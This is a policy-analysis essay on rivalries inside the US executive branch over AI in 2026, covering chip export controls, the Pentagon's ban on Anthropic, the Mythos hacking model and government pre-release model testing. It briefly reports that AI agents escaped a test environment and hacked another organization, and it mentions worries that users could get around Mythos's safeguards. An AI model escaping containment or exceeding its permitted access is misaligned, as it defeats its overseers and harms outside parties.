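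Caputo and Curi's sources say that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion three times in 2026, in May, in August and on 5 November, and that Lutnick and his undersecretary, Jeffrey Kessler, resisted. At a Situation Room meeting on 5 November, Bessent asked Lutnick why Commerce had not acted. Hegseth, Rubio and the trade representative sided with Bessent. Lutnick said he needed to check with the president, so the group went to the Oval Office that afternoon. Trump phoned Elon Musk for advice, then told them to get it done. Outside the Oval Office, Lutnick offered to develop some options and come back.

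Bessent confirmed part of this on television on 13 November. *Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him saying that Treasury, the Pentagon, State and the trade representative had wanted to blacklist Megaspeed for months, "but Commerce has the pen".

Commerce legally shares control of the Entity List with other departments. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) explains that a committee from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy decides who goes on the list, with Treasury joining where appropriate. The committee adds companies by majority vote. If Treasury had taken part, then Treasury, State and Defense could have outvoted Commerce, even if Energy had backed Lutnick. But Commerce chairs the committee and publishes its decisions, so it has several chances to delay a listing. A forecaster who had read only the regulations would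 have underestimated Lutnick's power.

### The rule of November 2026

On Sunday 15 November, ten days after the Oval Office meeting, Commerce released a rule on a related problem, which was that Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced chips but could rent time on them in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" Treasury and the National Security Council.

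Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, told Waldvogel and colleagues that this odd wording suggested Commerce had been "dragged kicking and screaming over the finish line". He may be exaggerating, since The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* had reported a few days earlier that Commerce was already completing such a rule, and that the rule could help the department answer its critics. Commerce may have been slow and embarrassed rather than opposed until the end.

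The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) summarises the rule. Exporters need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold for "significant" is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence. Data centres that already serve such Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

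On Monday morning, hours after the release, Trump left for Asia, where he was to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. He told reporters that he understood both sides and would make a decision, although the rule was no longer a proposal. "You can't say either is wrong or right," he said. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump also suggested Lutnick's delay was meant to avoid a "blow up" with China.

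Trump's remarks did not change the rule, and it took effect on 19 November. Four days later Nvidia's board reinstated Huang. He had resigned on 12 November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspect, without proof so far, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Trump had publicly favoured his return, while Bessent had argued for somebody from outside the company. Within hours of the board's decision, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other firms on the entity list, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Bessent had wanted the blacklisting for months.

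That did not end the dispute. *MAGA splinters further over Trump's Nvidia shocker* (Scribner, 2026) describes a backlash among Trump's supporters. By 4 December, some of his Republican allies privately feared impeachment, according to *Trump's Nvidia defense has his GOP allies privately fearing impeachment* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Lutnick had agreed to testify to a Senate committee on 10 December.

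The table compares the dates on which Trump reportedly made decisions about chips with the dates on which Commerce acted.

| Trump's decision | Date | Lutnick's view | What Commerce did | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 | 8 December 2025 | In favour | Changed its licensing policy on 13 January 2026 | 36 days |
| Act against suspected diversion | May 2026 | Against | Tightened its guidance on 31 May; blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November | Under a month; about six months |
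| Act against suspected diversion | August 2026 | Against | Blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November | About three months |
| Act against suspected diversion | 5 November 2026 | Against | Released the remote-access rule on 15 November; blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November | 10 days; 18 days |

Commerce took 36 days to loosen controls when Lutnick agreed with the president, and about six months to blacklist one company when he did not. Four decisions are too few to support a general rule, and the guidance of 31 May may have been Commerce's partial response to Trump's first approval. Still, the delays varied about tenfold for the same president, department and company. In *AI 2027*, the White House tightens chip exports within a month, which would have been a good forecast in November 2026 but not in May.

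### What Allison's models would have predicted about chips

Model I explains the general direction of policy fairly well. A government that wanted to stay ahead in AI and also keep a trade truce might sell China older chips, withhold the best ones, and announce a tough rule just before a summit so that it had something to bargain with. But Model I doesn't explain why the same measure was approved three times, since a single decision-maker would not need to repeat the approval.

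Treating the president, rather than the nation, as the single actor helps only if Trump kept changing his mind, which he may have done. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had met Trump privately to talk him out of the export limits. If Lutnick succeeded, Commerce's inaction over the summer followed the president's wishes, and the officials who thought they had a decision were relying on one he had since dropped. Trump's later behaviour supports this reading, since presidents rarely defend a subordinate who has defied them. He stood by Lutnick when the story broke (Curi 2026, *Trump sticks by Commerce Secretary Lutnick despite Nvidia inaction*), and a few days later he offered an excuse for the delay.

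Krasner could therefore say that the president got what he wanted. But a forecaster who had heard Trump say yes in May would have expected Megaspeed to be on the blacklist by June. Kohl found in 1975 that bureaucratic politics flourishes when a president is inattentive or has no clear preference, which describes the episode better. Trump paid attention at least three times, but in November he still told reporters that both sides had a point.

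Model II would have predicted the summer's delay. Commerce had spent a year loosening controls on China, and it was already dealing with Megaspeed through an investigation, its usual approach. In a joint statement quoted by ABC News, Commerce and the Justice Department said that the inquiry began in 2024, that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, and that Justice later took over the criminal case. Investigators sometimes have good reasons to delay blacklisting a suspect, and the listing was less urgent once Nvidia had stopped supplying the company. Lutnick's department was also prone to bottlenecks. Ball's interviewer cited reports that Lutnick personally approved every contract above $100,000, with more than 200 waiting at Commerce's weather and oceans agency.

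But Commerce blacklisted Megaspeed within 18 days of the scandal breaking, so slow routines cannot have been the main obstacle. Model II also gives no reason to expect Treasury to write a Commerce rule.

Model III accounts for more of the details, including Lutnick's private appeals to Trump, the strange press release and the mixed result of 23 November, but mostly in hindsight. In October, a forecaster using Model III could have identified the two camps and seen that Lutnick controlled the channel. The obvious prediction would have been further delay. To predict the November result, the forecaster would also have had to foresee a scandal that made the delay politically damaging.

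### The ban on Anthropic's models

The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic began over Claude for Government, a version of Anthropic's AI that the military used on classified networks. Pentagon officials told the Times that Anthropic gave them 25 pages of restrictions, and that months of talks reduced the list to two. Anthropic would not let the military use its products for surveillance of Americans at home or for fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, insisted on both restrictions at a meeting with Hegseth in February 2026. Hegseth replied that Raytheon does not tell the armed forces how to use its missiles.

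The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers federal systems. Trump also told civilian agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, according to The Hill's *White House, Pentagon drift apart on Anthropic fight* (2026). A judge paused Trump's instruction, and the lawsuits continued for the rest of the year. Civilian agencies had weeks of shutdowns and inconsistent access to the products.

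At first, the president and the Pentagon were on the same side, but they diverged about two months later, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The White House had once considered an order to remove Anthropic from government systems entirely. By around the start of May, it was discussing an order that might bring the company back, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* reports. At a Senate hearing that week, Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in May that Anthropic could do nothing to regain the department's favour.

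The NSA looks for weaknesses in the Pentagon's own networks and breaks into foreign ones, and its senior officials argued that this work would be much harder without Mythos. The agency got permission to use the model on an "experimental" basis despite the ban. One official who had recently left the government told the Times that shutting off Mythos would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

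The Air Force also wavered. In mid-July it told many of the country's largest military contractors to remove all Anthropic products from weapons and control software by 1 September or risk their business with the Pentagon. Within a month it told them to "stand by" and said they did not have to remove anything for now, but warned that the outcome of the lawsuits could change the instruction again. A Pentagon official said that the ban was absolute and that this reprieve was only temporary.

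Hegseth was in charge of the whole department, including the NSA and the Air Force. The Pentagon says it removed Claude from close to 100% of the military systems that had used it, the NSA used Mythos, and the Air Force reversed itself. There were divisions within one department as well as between departments, so a model with one player for the Pentagon and one for the White House would have left out the divisions inside the Pentagon.

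Contractors had to plan without knowing which instruction would last. An industry source told The Hill that most were taking a "dual-track approach", waiting for clarity while preparing to replace Anthropic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that preparing a replacement costs a contractor $2 million, and being caught without one costs $20 million in lost business. Preparing is then worthwhile if the chance of enforcement is above 10%. An order can therefore change what companies do even when half the government seems to be ignoring it. Lockheed Martin said it followed the direction of the president and the Pentagon, but did not say what it would do if the two conflicted.

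### What Allison's models would have predicted about Anthropic

An analyst using Model I would have expected the government to lift the ban once Mythos proved valuable, or else to stop using Mythos. A more sophisticated version of the model could explain why it did neither. Washington may have wanted to discourage other suppliers from setting conditions, and so punished Anthropic wherever a substitute existed but made an exception for hacking, where none did. The NSA's permission fits that strategy, but the Air Force's two letters do not. A former official also told the Times that "panic set in" when Mythos appeared, which makes a deliberate strategy seem less likely.

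Model II would have predicted that the NSA would keep using the best tool for its main mission, and that the Air Force would treat the ban as a compliance matter, with a letter, a deadline and a penalty. It would also have predicted that the military would be slow to remove Claude from its systems, which was wrong if the Pentagon's figure is right. The Pentagon had other AI companies under contract, and it says it put a new Google model into use within four days of its commercial release.

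Officials' jobs predicted their positions much better here than in the fight over chips. The NSA wanted the tool, and the Pentagon's leaders wanted suppliers that set no conditions. Model III also explains why Hegseth held out after the White House softened. He had insulted Amodei in public and would have lost face by retreating. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that when one agency makes policy through its own contract, others make exceptions for themselves because they do not want to be bound by its failed negotiation.

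The case shows less clearly whether officials obey the president. Trump never publicly ordered Hegseth to lift the designation or the NSA to give up Mythos, so neither defied a public order by keeping them. But a forecaster could not have inferred the government's policy from the president's opinion, because the White House warmed to Anthropic in the spring and the Air Force still threatened contractors over the company's products in July.

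### Commerce and OSTP at the G20

Ball's guess that officials would become choke points looked right by September 2026, when OSTP, his old office, hosted a meeting of G20 innovation ministers with Commerce in North Carolina. *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (Curi, 2026) describes two days that reflected the divide. On Tuesday OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios, interviewed Elon Musk and other technology leaders by video. Lutnick followed on Wednesday with guests including Huang and OpenAI's Sam Altman. Lutnick told Axios he had invited people "only in person".

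The evidence for a serious rift is weak. Curi attributes three criticisms to a source "familiar with the administration's thinking": that OSTP was an office of "thinkers" without Commerce's powers, that better coordination would have got Musk to attend the meeting in person, and that Kratsios brought up data centres after officials had planned to avoid the subject. All three reflect badly on OSTP, so the source probably favoured Commerce. Another source said Musk's team had always wanted to join by video. The White House called the story "fake news", and Kratsios said, "We're one team."

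More important for policy, the administration had still not settled what would replace the Diffusion Rule. In November, Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that formally repealed most of it. An analyst using Model III would instead have watched Commerce, which had the legal authority, and OSTP, which had taken over much of the White House's work on AI in 2025, so knowing about one rivalry was not enough to tell which one would matter.

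### How far to trust the reports

Most accounts of closed meetings come from people with a stake in the argument. Caputo and Curi interviewed six high-level sources, some of whom heard the discussions and some of whom were only briefed on them. Everyone else named as being in the Oval Office on 5 November wanted Lutnick to act, so his opponents had far more opportunities to tell their version. Waldvogel and colleagues also report that Trump had told Lutnick to pursue restrictions and that Lutnick resisted. If they spoke to the same people, their report adds little to the first. The articles also draw on some of the same outside critics, such as McGuire, who supports tighter controls and appears in the Post, the Times and Quartz.

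The official denials were narrow or vague. A Commerce spokesperson denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick but would not immediately comment on the other allegations, including that Trump had approved action three times. The response to Curi's story about the G20 was to call it "fake news" without identifying a mistake.

Some of the evidence does not depend on anonymous sources. Bessent named the departments on television, Commerce credited Treasury and the National Security Council with its rule in its own announcement, and Trump talked about "two opinions" in front of reporters. The Times saw a copy of the Air Force's second letter. This evidence shows that departments disagreed, that Commerce was slower than others wanted, and that the Air Force reversed itself. But the claim that Lutnick ignored an order that was still in force depends on Caputo and Curi's sources.

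Reporters also prefer conflict to agreement. Suppose a government makes 100 decisions about AI, departments fight over 10 of them, and journalists cover nine of the fights but only nine of the 90 quiet decisions. Half of the decisions in the news would then involve a fight, compared with a tenth of all decisions. The H200 policy of January 2026 was probably more typical. Trump announced it, and Commerce carried it out in five weeks. Ball's account may understate conflict, because he had just left a job he enjoyed and colleagues he admired.

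### A president who divides advisers on purpose

Trump might have wanted Bessent and Lutnick to disagree. Franklin Roosevelt was known for giving rivals overlapping jobs, which brought him more information and left the final decision with him. Before a meeting with Xi, Trump could also benefit from having one secretary threaten China while another reassured it. The rule came out the day before he left for Asia, and his friendly remarks followed within hours.

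The timing could suggest a deliberate strategy, but the scandal explains it just as well. Such a strategy should also have kept the dispute under Trump's control, but his Treasury secretary criticized a colleague on television, and members of Trump's own party turned against him over Nvidia. In the Anthropic case, Trump got no obvious benefit from the Air Force sending contractors an instruction in July and withdrawing it in August.

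If Trump planned the division over chips, the government had one decision-maker, but his approval in a meeting was not yet a decision. Forecasters would then need to look for actions that are harder to reverse, such as a published rule, a signed contract or the dismissal of the official causing the delay. Trump approved action on chips three times before Commerce published the November rule, and he did not dismiss Lutnick when the delay became public.

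## Whether alarm about AI makes agencies act together

Plan A, the AI Futures Project's recommended course, and Aschenbrenner's "The Project" both assume that officials who understand the danger of AI will act together. In Plan A, a series of "Mythos moments" convinces the US government that AI is getting out of control. In "The Project", astonishing AI persuades officials, scientists and company heads to join one national programme.

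The original Mythos moment came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company considered it too dangerous to release publicly. The government's response over the next seven months is a good test of the assumption that alarm makes agencies act together. Agency heads may agree that a danger is serious without sharing staff and information or settling who is in charge, so the test has to cover all of these.

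### From the announcement to a deleted web page

Officials knew about Mythos in February and were worried about critical infrastructure by April, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*, which summarizes reporting by Politico. They then met quietly with executives at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic was already letting selected organizations use Mythos to look for security flaws. On 30 April the administration blocked an expansion of the programme, according to the law firm Jones Walker.

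CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had a head start in evaluating models but lacked stable leadership. In April the AI researcher Collin Burns took over, but he held the job for only four days. Representative Ro Khanna (2026) of California later wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that many people attributed Burns's departure to the administration's hostility toward his former employer.

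On 5 May CAISI announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let it test their models before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to AI Law Wiki's *CAISI Agreements Expand to Google, Microsoft, xAI* (2026), the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, and Lutnick had made it the industry's primary point of contact within the government.

Three days later CAISI took the announcement off its website. Gold writes in *‘It feels like early COVID’*, a CNN report from the end of August, that the White House asked for the deletion because the page would conflict with an executive order Trump planned to sign. The agreements seem to have survived, since Gold still counted them among CAISI's strengths in August.

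The White House's public position shifted that same week. According to Uren (2026), in *The AI Regulation Knife Fight*, Politico reported on Tuesday that the administration might vet new models before release. By Thursday, officials were distancing themselves from tighter regulation, and on Friday a lobbyist complained that "there is no clarity".

### The contest over who tests models

The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, wanted to put a new testing centre in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, but Commerce officials objected. The Washington Post first reported this on 11 May in *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku. One of their sources called the dispute between Commerce and the national-security aides a "knife fight".

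Both sides had serious arguments, which even a government without rivalries would have had to weigh. The intelligence agencies know a great deal about hacking, and the NSA was already testing Mythos, as Defense One (2026) reported. According to The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself*, Commerce officials replied that companies would be less willing to cooperate with spies and that other countries would see the tests as part of a weapons programme. Uren points out that AI might also help people make biological or chemical weapons, which are not the NSA's speciality.

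A second dispute was harder to justify on the merits. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues report in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (2026) that the Treasury secretary thought Cairncross was too slow to protect banks and infrastructure from Mythos, and that the two disagreed about who was responsible for what. Axios reported that by mid-June Cairncross believed Treasury had become too involved.

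Bessent's alarm therefore led Treasury into work that other offices considered theirs. The draft order put Treasury in charge of a new clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, although the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the standards institute, NIST, usually handle such work. An industry source quoted in Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) could not see what expertise Treasury had.

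The same alarm also led some officials to work together. Bessent persuaded Wiles, the chief of staff, that Mythos could endanger the financial system, and she helped reopen communication with Anthropic while the Pentagon was still treating the company as a supply-chain risk.

### The cancelled order and the signed one

On Wednesday 20 May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch Trump sign the order the next afternoon. It called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning without telling the officials who had prepared the order. Axios reported that Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had also spoken to Trump since the previous evening. Trump told reporters that the order might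 get in the way of America's lead over China.

Trump was also hearing from people who thought the order was too weak. Days earlier, his former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 others in Trump's political movement had asked him to make testing mandatory.

A senior official told Politico that the departments had produced a text that was ready to sign and that the companies had agreed to abide by it. Trump then stopped it after talking to a former adviser and some executives, so feuding departments did not cause the cancellation. This fits Krasner's argument that presidents decide whose advice counts. It is also a problem for forecasters who expect a policy to follow once the agencies have agreed on one.

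The Daily Beast, following Politico, wrote that negotiations were "back to square one". But Trump signed the order on 2 June, only 12 days after the cancelled ceremony. Pompilio (2026) noted in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the text was nearly identical to a draft that had leaked on 22 May.

The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) describes two notable differences between the draft and the signed version. The signed version cut the government's early access to a model from at most 90 days to at most 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14. The signed version also required the three departments in charge to consult the Commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, whereas the draft had them consult the head of NIST directly. This easily overlooked change gave Lutnick, the Commerce secretary, a formal place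 in the process.

The order does not name CAISI. The Next Web wrote that the draft would have given the centre a formal mandate, which may have been true of an earlier version. Sacks, who had helped stop the draft, praised the order the day it was signed, according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). Sean Cooksey of BGR, formerly Vance's lawyer, concluded that Sacks had won on delay but lost the larger dispute.

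The shorter review period also made the scheme easier to run. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite a recent three-month stretch in which companies released six models. At that rate, six reviews would be under way at any time if each took 90 days, and two if each took 30. CAISI has roughly 30 staff, so it could assign about five people to each model with 90-day reviews and about 15 with 30-day reviews.

The order is stronger than the word "voluntary" suggests. The 30 days run before a developer gives a model to "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose, rather than before public release. Just Security argues that those partners could have privileged access indefinitely, which would give officials considerable control over the market if companies cooperate.

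### Lutnick's letter to Anthropic

Soon after Trump signed the order, Lutnick signed a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, without waiting for the new testing scheme. Amazon had raised safety concerns about Anthropic with Bessent, and officials worried that users could get around the restrictions built into Mythos and its public version, Fable. Anthropic then took down both models. Gold places the controls before the order, but Axios, reporting during the G7 summit in mid-June, dated the letter to the previous week.

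Anthropic called the action overblown and said it had no basis in technical facts. Around then, the White House also pressed OpenAI to limit its top model to government-approved partners, and OpenAI objected that this was unsustainable. By the end of August the government had settled both disputes, and the companies had released the models widely.

Frazier and Rozenshtein had predicted something like this on 26 May, warning that without an orderly process, the White House would respond to an AI threat with whatever it could put together quickly under political pressure. By the time of Lutnick's letter, Trump had signed an order creating such a process, but the agencies still had about seven weeks to design it.

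The letter needed only one department's legal authority, but other people at the top of the government evidently supported it. Lutnick was not defying the White House. A senior official told Axios that he was "doing a great job", and Lutnick stood beside Trump at the president's G7 press conference. Bessent was also involved, at least as the person Amazon contacted.

Axios reported that the clash between Bessent and Cairncross deepened after the dispute with Anthropic, and that Cairncross's head of policy planned to leave.

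### CAISI's silence and the unpublished framework

Meanwhile, the White House was restraining CAISI. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its tests while agencies carried out the new order. Gold's sources add that CAISI could not attend interagency meetings. On 26 June, in *CAISI Letter*, Senator Ted Budd (2026) asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to let the centre keep working alongside the NSA and publish what it could.

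The White House kept CAISI's staff out of meetings with other agencies just as those agencies were designing a testing scheme, even though CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. This is the best evidence that alarm did not make agencies pool what they knew. However, CAISI was not completely cut off, because the NSA was already working with it.

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August, and the agencies did not publish any framework they had completed by then. Gold reported that at the end of the month AI companies were still confused about which kinds of models the government would review. A White House official said only that work with industry on implementation was continuing. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the scheme had no established criteria for choosing trusted partners, and that the NSA director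 both sets the standard for a "covered frontier model" and decides which models meet it.

Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported on 6 October that voluntary reviews were nonetheless taking place within Commerce and had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Commerce had therefore kept the work that Cairncross wanted to move to the intelligence agencies, although the NSA could decide which models count. It is unclear how much of this the June order achieved, because CAISI had been testing models by agreement for years.

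### The attempt to centralize

A second alarm came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that a group of AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked another organization. Anthropic and Meta soon reported similar incidents. Trump responded by asking the industry to police itself. On 29 September he hosted AI executives at the White House, and their companies signed a voluntary accord (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). By early November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises.

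On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it would coordinate federal AI policy and consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure companies and AI developers. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027.

Scott Kupor, Clayton's co-chair and the head of the federal personnel office, told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" on the need to win. But Curi describes rival camps within the group. Bessent and Wiles had been encouraging some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, were wary of anything that might slow development.

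In May, Politico's sources had put Michael and Hegseth in the camp that feared too little regulation. Michael may want strict measures to keep AI away from China but few rules at home, or one set of sources may have misjudged him. A forecaster who still relied on the May camps in October could have been wrong about him. Within a few weeks, Sacks went from supporting the draft order to opposing it, and then praised the signed version.

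The task force might not centralize much. Kupor suggested it could end up recommending that different agencies regulate different parts of AI. Ashley Gold (2026) reports in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the task force was concentrating on existing law instead of asking for new powers.

The White House also moved to take more control of the testing centre, by then renamed CAISSI. According to the report that Reuters relayed, a White House official blamed coordination problems with Commerce for the October plan to put three of the centre's senior officials under Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre with him. If so, he made the offer around the time of the Mythos announcement, before the "knife fight" in May. He may have wanted help, or he may have offered to share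 the centre so that Commerce would not lose it.

According to an Associated Press story that ABC News carried on 8 November, CAISI's officials had been asked informally to report to the White House, but the centre still belonged to Commerce and was not publishing its research. Critics worried that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others hoped that being closer to Trump would bring it more attention and money.

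### Measuring the delays

The table lists how long the main steps took. Some entries are ranges because the sources give only the months of the Mythos announcement and OpenAI's disclosure.

| Step | Who had to act | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the announcement of CAISI's agreements | White House and CAISI | 5 May | 8 May | 3 days |
| Get Mythos and Fable withdrawn | Commerce, then Anthropic | Lutnick's letter in June | Both models offline | About a week |
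| Revive the cancelled order | President | 21 May | 2 June | 12 days |
| Respond to Mythos with an order | Several departments and the president | Announcement in April | 2 June | 5–9 weeks |
| Put one official in charge of AI policy after the July incidents | President | OpenAI's disclosure in July | 4 October | 9–14 weeks |
| Publish a testing framework | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, in consultation with four other offices | 2 June | Not public by 9 October | More than 18 weeks |

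The steps that needed a decision from one office mostly took days, while those that needed several agencies to produce something took weeks or months. Part of the difference comes from the tasks, since designing a classified test for hacking ability is harder than signing a letter and would take time even if one agency did it alone. Trump was also slow to appoint a coordinator after July, which shows that a decision can wait for months even when only the president has to make it.

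In *AI 2027*, the White House places officials in OpenBrain's management within a month of the leak about Agent-4. Lutnick's letter came at least as quickly. The testing framework took much longer than anything the White House attempts at that stage of the story, even though companies' participation was voluntary.

### Rivalry or ordinary deliberation

One explanation for these months is that alarm made the rivalry worse by raising the value of winning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an office values control of model testing at 10 in an ordinary year and at 100 after Mythos. If fighting for control does the office 20 units of harm and gives it an even chance of winning, the expected gain rises from 5, which is less than the harm, to 50, which is more. Every office that makes this calculation joins the fight when the country most needs them to cooperate.

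Several facts are consistent with alarm about AI making agencies compete rather than act together. Cairncross proposed a new centre in the intelligence office when Commerce already had one. Treasury took on cybersecurity work. Dean Ball, who had negotiated the 2025 Action Plan, remembered almost no turf wars from that time, but a year later officials were describing relations between agencies as a knife fight. Ball had expected conflict to increase as the term went on, however, so the passage of time could explain part of the change.

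The other explanation is that the government argued about a new problem for a few weeks, as it should, and then settled on central control. Trump signed an order within nine weeks of the announcement, whereas Ball had needed two and a half months to clear a plan that contained only recommendations. The arguments in May improved the policy in at least one way, since a 30-day review is more practical than a 90-day one for such a small centre. By autumn the president had a coordinator and was taking control of the testers. White House spokespeople insisted throughout that the president's team was working closely together.

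Both explanations account for events up to 2 June, but the rivalry explanation fits later events better. If the May dispute had been ordinary deliberation, the order should have settled it. Instead, the conflict between Bessent and Cairncross deepened, CAISI stayed out of meetings, and a White House official was still complaining about Commerce in October. In November, central control consisted of a temporary task force and an informal reporting line. A week after the Associated Press described that arrangement, Commerce published a chip rule that Treasury and the National Security Council had written for it. The Treasury and Commerce secretaries were then at the height of another fight.

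The rivalry explanation still has limits. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous officials who were parties to the dispute. Treasury, Commerce and the cyber director's office also all accepted that the government should examine powerful models before release, and none of them is on record as wanting to ignore Mythos. Alarm helped produce agreement on a modest policy in about two months, but after seven months it had not led to a lasting decision about who was in charge.

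Plan A could reasonably assume that a shock would put AI at the top of the president's agenda. But a verified slowdown would require diplomats, intelligence agencies and technical inspectors to share people and secrets, and after Mythos the White House kept its most experienced testers away from the other agencies.

### What one department can do alone

Lutnick's letter is a problem for both sides of the argument over whether the US government acts as a single actor. Defenders of a president-centred picture can point out that the government forced a leading AI company to withdraw its best models within about a week, with no committee to negotiate the terms. Critics of *AI 2027* find that kind of speed implausible. But a department made the decision using its own powers, and nothing in the order Trump had signed days earlier suggested it would do so.

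Division within the government made fast action easier here. Critics of the unitary-actor assumption can say they would have looked at Commerce's powers and taken that possibility seriously, but they usually treat division as a source of delay. Suppose four offices could each respond to an alarming model, and each independently has a 30% chance of wanting to act in a given month. If all four must agree, the chance of action is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. If any one of them can act alone, it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. The gap would be smaller in practice, because real offices respond to the same news and the president can overrule them. But a divided government may still be slow to carry out joint plans and quick to take drastic steps that one department has the authority to take alone.

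Such steps also tend to depend more on the department's tools than on the problem. Commerce controls exports, so it treated a weakness in a model's safeguards as an export problem. The Pentagon buys technology, so it had punished Anthropic through procurement. Neither tool was designed to assess whether a model is safe. Lutnick's letter determined who could use two finished products, whereas the most important decisions in *AI 2027* concern a system that OpenBrain uses internally to build its successor. Export law might apply to some of that work, such as work that foreign staff could access, but Commerce had not shown that it could stop a company from training a more powerful model.

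The letter also put pressure on companies to take part in the voluntary scheme. A company that declines an NSA review knows that Commerce can impose controls within days, and it may prefer 30 days of testing to the sudden loss of a product. If so, the unilateral action reinforced the joint process, although nothing in the sources suggests that anyone planned this.

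## Whether courts, Congress and the states can redirect the executive

A company can sue a department that acts alone, even if nobody else in the government will stop it. Anthropic did so in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March 2026, after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. By the end of September it had won in San Francisco and lost in Washington, and both results still stood in late November.

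### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic needed two cases because Defense Secretary Hegseth had used two laws. Section 3252 of the military code, which originated in a 2010 defence bill, lets the Pentagon keep risky suppliers out of its national-security computer systems. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 grants a similar power but defines risk more broadly. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that a company excluded under the 2018 Act has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. No other court can hear that challenge, whereas a challenge under Section 3252 starts in an ordinary trial court.

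| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 Act |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Anthropic's emergency request | Granted on 26 March | Refused on 8 April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the Pentagon by 2–1, 25 September |
| Effect | Agencies may not enforce the government-wide ban or the Section 3252 designation | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its supply chain |
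| Next step | The government appealed the March injunction, and both sides agreed to wait for the Washington ruling | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, dated three days after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive that they were "very close" to agreeing on a contract, which Lin thought nobody would write to a suspected saboteur.

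Lin also faulted the Pentagon for skipping its own procedures. Its regulations require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The undersecretary's office took no part in the March decision, and its absence helped undo that decision in August because Lin insisted that the Pentagon follow its procedures.

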